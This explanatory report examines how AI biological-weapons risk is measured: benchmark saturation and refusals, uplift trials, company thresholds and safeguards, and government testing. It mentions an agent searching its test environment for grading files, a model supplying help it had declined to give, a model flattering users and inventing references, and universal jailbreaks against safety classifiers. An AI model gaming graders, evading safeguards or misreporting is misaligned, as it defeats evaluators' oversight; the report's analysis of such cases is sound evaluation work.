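A VCT question comes with a list of possible answers, which a novice in a laboratory doesn't have. Even with that list, GPT-5.5 got 48% of the questions at least partly wrong. A novice's confidence is also a poor guide to which answers to trust. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident in an answer.

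A high score is better evidence of what a trained biologist, who can check the replies, could get from a model than of what a novice could. SecureBio reached a similar view after its experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. They thought the model would be of limited use to novices because its replies tended to stay general, but that it might still help experienced people choose a direction and spot obstacles.

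Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a mid-2025 review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that rising scores should make even people who think hands-on skill is the main barrier somewhat more concerned. Expert virologists don't seem to treat physical skill as much more important than the other bottlenecks, and the VCT does test the tacit knowledge that can be put into words.

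### Saturation and refusals

A benchmark saturates when models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI found that most published benchmarks in this area, except the VCT, were close to saturation by mid-2025. It also thought the saturated ones had been less informative to begin with. For example, part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can find errors that its makers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI now uses a test based on real errors in protocols that experts wrote.

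Models can still score higher on the VCT, but comparing them with experts no longer helps much to tell new models apart. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other.

Epoch AI argues that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. But a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. The VCT and the two tests modelled on it count a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen questions, so its raw score is a very poor measure of its knowledge.

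SecureBio also calculates a corrected score that counts only the questions a model answers, and on that measure Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5. The corrected score can overstate a model's ability, because the model may have answered only the easy questions. For example, a model that refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets seven of the other ten right has a raw score of 7% and a corrected score of 70%. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the GPT-5.5 tests, and the model refused none of the VCT questions.

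Reflection tested models' willingness to help, which is separate from their ability, with 398 high-risk requests that SecureBio recommends refusing. Ten of the 13 open-weight models refused at most 35.9% of the time. An apparent refusal can also contain help. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a task, offer a safer alternative and then supply much of the answer it had declined to give.

### Agents

Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that can run software, search the web and take many steps towards a goal. SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. In the design task, three of the open-weight models passed the automatic checks on every attempt. The task has only ten target sequences, and passing the checks doesn't show that a design would work in a laboratory.

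Physical experiments provide some evidence that models can do the automation task. Chan and colleagues report that code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. A person still has to own the robot, set it up and supply it with materials.

Agents also create new problems for testers. Beam, Reflection's own model, searched its test environment for files that might reveal how the grading worked. It found nothing useful, but an agent could find the answers if a tester carelessly left them there. In another set of nine tasks that required biological design tools, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

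### Biological design tools

When the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the design tools in March 2025, they noted a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the tools' biosecurity risks (*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025). They also judged that the tools had limited ability to predict how an organism causes disease, according to a University of Virginia summary with the same title (2025).

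A shortage of data was a large part of the reason. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) explains that the National Academies found good datasets scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. A tool can't learn to predict a trait reliably without suitable examples of it, so a new dataset can give early warning of a new ability. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes the policy the review recommended, in which governments would decide in advance what to do if a tool gained a particular ability and would avoid blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

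Since then, researchers have used two AI models trained on DNA, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs produced working viruses. AI can therefore help design a whole functioning virus, at least when it is small and researchers start from a well-studied natural example. It is less clear how original the designs are, because the experiments reportedly produced substantially novel designs, but a later analysis found that Evo 2's working designs stayed close to known sequences.

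The result doesn't overturn the National Academies' view of pathogenesis. A virus that can reproduce in bacteria can't necessarily infect people, and a dangerous human virus would also need to spread, cause disease and survive the immune response. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and an experiment had confirmed that it worked. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any responsible scientist would run that experiment and a hostile programme wouldn't publish it.

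Anthropic's chatbot Claude, working on its own, has also designed new proteins, and laboratory tests confirmed that they attach to their chosen targets. However, such proteins are far simpler than a virus.

Restricting training data offers partial protection. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later partly undid that exclusion, but the resulting model had only modest predictive ability. Testing still covers a small part of the field. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of them in detail.

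### Why benchmarks reach policymakers first

During eight days of access to GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran four question sets, two sets of agent tasks and the conversations with experts. Reflection asked each of 13 models 503 questions from the same four question sets, repeating each question three times. Software or other AI models graded all 19,617 answers.

Benchmarks are expensive to build but cheap to run. METR puts the cost of one at $2.9 million, more than Active Site's whole trial cost. But the builders pay most of that only once, so if they test 100 models, the construction cost comes to $29,000 per model. A trial needs new participants, supplies and supervision every time. Active Site's trial also took about six months to publish, and newer models were out by then.

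An official can get a benchmark score for a model on the day it is released, but may never get results from a trial of that model. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks are also the only evaluations whose results are easy to compare between companies and over time.

These scores can lead companies to act quickly. The Center for AI Safety credits the paper that introduced the VCT with prompting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to add safeguards. The paper proposed excluding the most dangerous virology skills from public systems while giving vetted researchers access to them. It argued that expert-level help with such methods is itself a dual-use technology, meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses. A company can act on that argument without waiting for a laboratory trial. But the score doesn't measure how much the model would have helped an attacker, so it can't show how much safety the restriction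 adds.

Benchmark results come out faster than results from trials with people, which probably raises perceived uplift. Officials hear that each new model beats experts on benchmarks, while a trial that finds little uplift is reported months later and covers models that people have stopped using. Officials can reasonably call the trial outdated, but a newer benchmark score doesn't measure how much the newer model helps people.

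Epoch AI suggests running physical trials regularly, perhaps every six months. Researchers could then check whether higher benchmark scores correspond to more success in the laboratory. So far they have one sizeable trial to compare with the scores, and the best-known model in it scored 43.8% on the VCT. A trial with models that score above 50% would give them a second point of comparison.

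## What AI companies report about their models

AI companies run many of the same benchmarks as outside testers, but they also have to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for making that decision. The policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards.

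### How a threshold works

A threshold is a written description of an ability a model might have. The company runs relevant tests, and senior staff judge from the results whether the model has that ability. If they think it does, or can't show that it doesn't, the company adds safeguards.

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which it now calls CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the first "CBRN uplift" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) level in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases Anthropic's wording for known weapons from its *Risk Report* (February 2026), OpenAI's wording from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

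| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Meaningful assistance | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| With what | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A set of reference scenarios |
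| Baseline | The public internet, according to the accompanying threat description | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the threshold |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so a new model can reach "High" even if it adds nothing to what the previous year's chatbots offered. This means small gains from one release to the next can't add up unnoticed. But the rating doesn't show whether the newest model is more dangerous than what people already have.

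None of the three policies gives a number for how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't quantify how much a model must contribute to that harm. The companies quantify the contribution only through tests they choose themselves.

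The companies also make the final decision themselves. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Anthropic has since given a limited role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

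A company may add safeguards because it believes its model gives dangerous help, or only because its tests can no longer rule that out. The safeguards can be identical in both cases, so readers have to check the wording of the company's decision to learn what it found.

### The trial behind ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the first time it had used this set of protections against misuse and theft of a model. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. Because test results were improving, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop biological weapons, though it did not claim that the model would.

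The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
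| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold at a ratio of 2.8. Opus 4 scored below this on the test, but Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. It did not apply them to Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day.

With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. If "± 13%" describes the uncertainty in the average, the Opus 4 ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3, so it could be above or below 2.8. If it describes the spread between participants, the average is less uncertain. In its February 2026 summary of the trial, Anthropic doesn't say which it is, and gives neither the number of participants nor a range for the control group. That range matters because every ratio in the table depends on the control score. If the control group had averaged 22%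 instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have produced a ratio of 2.86, which is above 2.8.

The 2.53 figure compares the scores given to plans. A score of 63% means that a plan earned 63% of the available marks, not that it had a 63% chance of working. Every participant with Opus 4 made critical failures, so none of their plans would have worked in reality. Nothing in the trial supports the claim that people with Opus 4 are 2.53 times as likely to build a weapon.

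Active Site's laboratory trial that summer also included Opus 4 and found no clear gain on its core tasks. The two results are compatible because Anthropic measured the quality of written plans, not laboratory work.

Other tests gave results similar to the planning trial's. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days and thought it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding. They thought Sonnet 4 offered some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Anthropic, SecureBio and two contractors also built long virology tasks for AI agents, with a warning threshold of 0.8. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the best models with ASL-3 safeguards had scored 0.89 and 0.91 on the two tasks, and the best models without them had scored 0.76 and 0.64.

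Anthropic no longer uses the Virology Capabilities Test to make decisions about its models, because even those with weaker safeguards outscore the experts. One of these models scored 39.7%. Anthropic now reports the results only to show the trend in scores.

Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves these trials for models below the frontier, because the trials are expensive and it gives its most capable models ASL-3 safeguards anyway. This is sensible if the only question is which safeguards to use, but it leaves the public with no comparable measurement for the models people most want to know about. The 2.53 figure appeared next to Opus 4.6 in the February 2026 report, but it came from a model released nine months earlier.

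### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI first applied its "High" classification in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. "High" meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, the safety document that a company publishes with a model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but had chosen to act as if it could. The safeguards included training the model to refuse risky requests, automated monitors that checked conversations as they happened, and bans for people who broke the rules.

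OpenAI likewise said it was "treating" GPT-5 as High in August 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It published mainly results from question sets and tests by outside experts, so there was no uplift figure like Anthropic's 2.53 to debate. OpenAI had run a trial in 2024, but it tested GPT-4, a much weaker model.

Google DeepMind sets an early warning line below each of its thresholds so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before answering, had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the warning line for CBRN uplift. It had not established whether the model had reached the threshold. In November it concluded that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the threshold, because its answers were accurate and occasionally actionable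 but generally not complete or detailed enough to give significant help.

Within about ten weeks in the summer of 2025, three companies announced a biological warning or new biological safeguards. All three said they were uncertain, and some of their evidence overlapped. SecureBio, for example, has supplied tests to, or run tests for, both Anthropic and OpenAI. An official could easily mistake the announcements for three separate findings that AI helps people make weapons.

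### From "could not rule out" to "likely"

Anthropic's wording has become stronger since then. In February 2026 it wrote that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons, but that it was highly uncertain. Two months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it initially offered only to selected organisations. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" and adds that the model's specific, actionable information could save even experts substantial time. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the company's published evidence, reports that by the release of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic was treating several of its models as having the ability.

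| Date | Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out | – |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | – |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning reached | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Potentially" met | Not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | – |
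| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely met | – |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as met | Not reached |

The word "likely" makes the 2026 judgement a claim about ability, no longer just an admission of ignorance. But the claim is still about what would happen outside the tests. Anthropic explained in February that it can't easily infer from strong test results how much a model would help someone through a complex project lasting months. The company doesn't know how skilled attackers would be and has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

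Anthropic's more recent trials have also moved away from testing the people CB-1 describes. In late 2025, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 by giving biologists with doctorates a written virology task. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a trial of 33 such experts, reported with Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a ratio of about 1.7. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

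These trials tested experts, which no published laboratory trial has done, but they measured only what participants wrote. A gain for people with doctorates also doesn't show that people with an undergraduate degree would benefit, since they are less able to spot a model's mistakes. It is plausible that Mythos Preview crossed the threshold for known weapons, but nobody has published a trial in which novices using the model came close to making anything.

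### What the safeguards have to do

Anthropic's policy allows a model to reach the threshold for known weapons if the company can make a strong argument that the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The risk Anthropic reports therefore depends on the safeguards as well as the model. In February 2026 it rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", while accepting that its models might have the dangerous ability.

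Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests and replies and block dangerous ones. The company pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for finding a general way to bypass them, and more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. It also monitors for bypass methods sold online and has tighter security around the model's files. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers because their work requires it. A single large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic also supplies models without the classifiers to US government users with security clearances.

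Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to work perfectly. It originally predicted that a widely known and highly effective way to bypass them would exist on no more than 10–20% of days. As of February it knew of no such case, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the weaknesses that outside hackers and testers reported.

Anthropic thinks occasional failures are tolerable because making a biological weapon takes months, and a non-expert would need dozens of answers over that time. Someone who gets help on only a few scattered days would probably get stuck. Anthropic admits that it isn't sure of this, since a person might get a detailed plan in one session and then work alone. In its own trial, participants with Opus 4 wrote much better plans than the control group in only two days, although all of these plans still contained critical failures. As models make fewer such errors,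 the assumption that an attacker needs months of help will become harder to defend.

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the company's account, which appeared in a second risk report in August 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop the kind of person the safeguards exist for.

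Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, although Sonnet 5 may have missed conversations that mattered. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

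The February report did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It made the change because it had misjudged where its safeguards were running, not because of new evidence about the model's biological ability. Benchmarks and uplift trials could not have revealed this mistake.

### Novel weapons and a changed threshold

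Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is whether a model could substantially help a team with expertise and moderate resources develop something worse than any past pandemic. The company considers this much harder than making a known weapon. In February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 could not give such a team substantial help.

On automated tests, Opus 4.6 and its predecessor looked very capable. The table compares their scores with those of human experts.

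| Test | Claude | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.603 | 0.14 |
| Routine analysis of genetic data (Opus 4.5) | 0.732 | 0.623 |
| Difficult analysis of biological data | 0.615 | 0.573 |

Opus 4.6 also passed the lower warning line on all six of a set of computer-based biology tasks, and the upper line on three.

The reassurance came from tests in which people judged the work. In a trial with PhD biologists, the written protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous ability. It reports no sample size or range for the 5.6 figure, but the figure is about three times the threshold, so a modest error would not change the conclusion. In another trial, experts wrote reports on novel biological methods. Some of the reports worried some reviewers, but none worried all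 of them. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it useful for summarising papers and producing ideas quickly. They also found that it flattered them, invented references and couldn't reliably distinguish good ideas from implausible ones.

Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, which was higher than its rating for known weapons at the time. Its classifiers did not cover all the uses that could contribute to a novel weapon. Extending them would have blocked much legitimate research, and the company was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth that loss to society.

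Anthropic has since changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" such teams to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that the models may give significant uplift would have come close to admitting that they met the threshold.

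The change is reasonable in one respect, because almost any good research tool significantly helps a trained team, so the old wording may have covered too much to be useful. But a reader who sees "threshold not reached" in both February and August could conclude that nothing has happened, when Anthropic's view of its models' abilities has changed a good deal. The change is clearer in its September report on misuse. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic described models from 2025, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For today's models, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot make that same assurance". It had already been unable to rule out such help for novices, and now it cannot rule it out for experts.

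Anthropic has responded by restricting a wider range of biological questions on its newest models. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also describes this shift, as well as attempted misuse, including research at a military institution whose purpose outsiders could not establish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, almost none of which involved the company's most capable models. The cases are evidence that people with worrying affiliations want AI help with biology, but they don't show how much the models helped them.

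*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably doesn't reach the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the evidence is thin. The finding rests mostly on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026. With so few experts, replacing one or two of them might have changed the overall impression.

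The review also says that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, may have underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The review estimates that the humans had between two and ten times the resources, based partly on what such scientists earn. A comparison of costs can't show whether the model needed more tokens. Testing it with several budgets would, because a score that kept rising with the budget would mean that the reported one was too low. The review asks Anthropic to do this or to justify the limit it chose.

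### Redactions and the SecureBio review

Outsiders can check only some of this reasoning, because the companies withhold part of it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which set out the case for the Opus 4 safeguards, is a redacted version of an internal document. The full version contains information that could help attackers, as well as proprietary information and unfinished analysis, which are not information hazards.

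Anthropic removed an entire section on safeguards from its February 2026 risk report. It also removed one of the eight ways it had considered that an attacker might get help, and details about exemptions and known weaknesses. It gave public safety as the reason for most of these cuts, which is credible because a list of weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. But the cuts also mean that the public can't see some of the facts behind the report's conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the British research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

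SecureBio's 2026 review of the unredacted chemical and biological section was an attempt to address this problem. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 cites the review as an example of how a third party can reach public conclusions about risk if a company shares the non-public data behind its decision and answers follow-up questions, and it calls for the same with every major release. Anthropic had shown a version of Mythos 5.1 to outside testers for other risks, such as a model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside testing for chemical and biological weapons risks.

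SecureBio knows the subject well, but Anthropic had already consulted it on the threats described in the report and used several of its tests. An assessor with no part in that work might be more willing to question the choice of tests.

Even with access to the redacted text, a reviewer would not have found the gap on the contractor platforms, because Anthropic's February report did not consider those platforms. The reviewer would have had to ask where the classifiers were running and check the answer against the company's systems. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but according to The Next Web it had not done so when the report came out.

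## How company and public evaluations are weighed against each other

A company's risk report shows outsiders only the tests and results the company chose to publish. Governments and academics run their own evaluations, but with different access and interests. An official who wants to know how much a model helps therefore has to combine results that often aren't directly comparable.

### What each side can see

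Developers know the most about their own models. They can test a model months before release, remove its safeguards, and later read the logs of what people ask it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). An outside evaluator without the logs would have struggled to find those users. But logs don't show what people went on to do in a laboratory, and developers have no logs for open-weight models that people run themselves.

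Governments know more about biological weapons than AI companies do. An official who has read classified records of past weapons programmes may be able to tell whether a model's answer about a secret step is right, when a company's biologists could only guess. Intelligence agencies may also know who is trying to make a weapon and what obstacles they face.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can combine this knowledge with access close to a developer's. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft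 and xAI, also allow testing in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Britain made a similar link in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release that named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, as a partner in assessing the risks.

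Academics usually have the least access, but they can publish methods that others can check. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, sets a warning line for biology that combines several published tests. The line includes the experts' score of 60.5% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge and a refusal rate of at least 80% on harmful questions. Most of the models tested crossed it. Readers who disagree with the line can change it and rerun the tests, which nobody outside government can do with a classified result.

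Models may have seen the questions in public tests during training. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, gives this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. Keeping a test secret avoids this problem, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions were good.

### What the British institute found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an unusually detailed government account of what AI models can do in biology. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems.

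On a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or roughly 83%. In mid-2025, models also beat experts for the first time on troubleshooting questions that included photographs, such as those of bacterial colonies.

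The institute also asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds aren't the same as chances. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and an 80% chance gives odds of 4. The institute's summary of this result doesn't include the two groups' success rates, and the risk ratio depends heavily on them:

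| Success with internet only | Success with AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded. The article also says that the institute tested the capability in a real laboratory, but the institute describes something narrower. It used language models to score AI-written protocols out of ten for feasibility, and tested some of those protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. The 4.7 figure is about what non-experts wrote.

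The institute has also run laboratory studies with novices, but has published only a brief description of them. It reports that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The description gives no success rates or comparison group, so it doesn't show uplift. The novices who used the model more may have succeeded more often because they were more diligent. Active Site found no link between model use and success in cell culture.

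The institute and Active Site used quite different methods but found similar weaknesses in models from about the same period. In one of the institute's less alarming results, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a small circle of DNA that biologists use as a tool), but struggled to produce a complete design, for instance because they put the pieces in the wrong order. In Active Site's trial, many participants with AI also chose wrong combinations of DNA.

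Government tests may add the most to company evaluations when they examine safeguards, because a company has an interest in its own defences scoring well. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested, but the work involved had grown. For biological requests, an expert needed ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. These results are compatible with Anthropic's statement that it knew of no widely known and highly effective way past its classifiers, because the institute's experts were looking for weaknesses that the public didn't know about. However, a sufficiently skilled attacker might still get through.

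### What the United States has published

The administration's AI Action Plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with the developers and other agencies, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. But little of what CAISI has learned about biology is public. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, notes that CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of an Anthropic model but warned that limited time and resources had constrained the work.

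DualChem, the first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, came out in October 2026, after the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI ran it on roughly 30 models, which got about 50% right, while the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale AI's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the benchmark can't measure that because it involved no novices.

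The government has also withheld some of its procedures. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even laboratory work can be published openly, though. Los Alamos, a government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, published enough detail about its pilot for readers to find an inconsistency in the results.

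The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarizes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, describes a possible compromise. Several participants wanted evaluators to publish their general findings and share sensitive details through protected channels. The British institute already does something like this by publishing scores and withholding the details of high-risk tasks. Other governments and state legislators can use those scores, but they can't use a classified CAISI result unless someone with clearance tells them what to conclude.

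### Who gains from which answer

A company has a reason to understate risk, because reporting that a model is dangerous can force it to delay the release or add safeguards that annoy customers. Critics also suspect companies of overstating risk, because a dangerous model sounds powerful and strict rules may be harder for smaller competitors to afford.

OpenAI's 2024 assessment of o1 partly fits the first suspicion. According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but rated the risk "limited" because making a weapon requires hands-on skills that a model can't replace. OpenAI had evidence about the model's answers but relied on an assumption about everything else. Anthropic's new wording for its novel-weapons threshold also fits the suspicion. However, both criticisms rely on facts that the companies themselves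 published.

Anthropic and OpenAI added costly safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were needed, which is hard to explain if companies mainly wanted to play down risk. Those decisions fit better with the suspicion that companies exaggerate risk, although they also fit sincere caution or a wish to avoid blame. Other cases count against exaggeration, because a company that wanted to advertise danger would have had little reason to publicise them. OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 that found no statistically significant effect, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, and an industry body helped pay for the Active Site trial, which found no significant gain.

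Neither suspicion explains the whole record. It is more useful to check whether the company set its threshold before the test, reported the number of participants and let someone else see the data than to ask whether its statement goes against its own interest. People often give extra weight to statements of that kind, but "we cannot rule out" could be an admission of risk or an advertisement for the model.

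Evaluators other than companies also have something at stake. Some of Peppin's co-authors worked at Cohere and Mistral, AI developers for which a finding of low risk is convenient. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, funded the Federation of American Scientists meeting. Government evaluators depend on companies for early access to models, and they can use a finding of danger to argue for a larger budget.

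Britain also wants AI companies to invest. The press release announcing its institute's new name and security mission also announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. In October 2026 the government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, with OpenAI and Anthropic committing a further £200 million in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The institute will get another £120 million. The credits go to the new lab, not the institute that tests the companies' models, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain's ambition to be an "honest broker" on AI and quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who now works for Anthropic.

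Other specialists have also moved between employers in this field. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices, joined OpenAI in June 2026. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's capacity to test models for national security risks, moved from government to RAND, as she discussed on a RAND (2026) podcast. Officials shouldn't treat a company, its contractor and a government institute as three wholly independent sources, though these moves don't show that anyone's results are biased. Few people know both AI and biosecurity, so a rule against such moves might leave governments with no qualified evaluators.

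### Two opposed readings of the evidence

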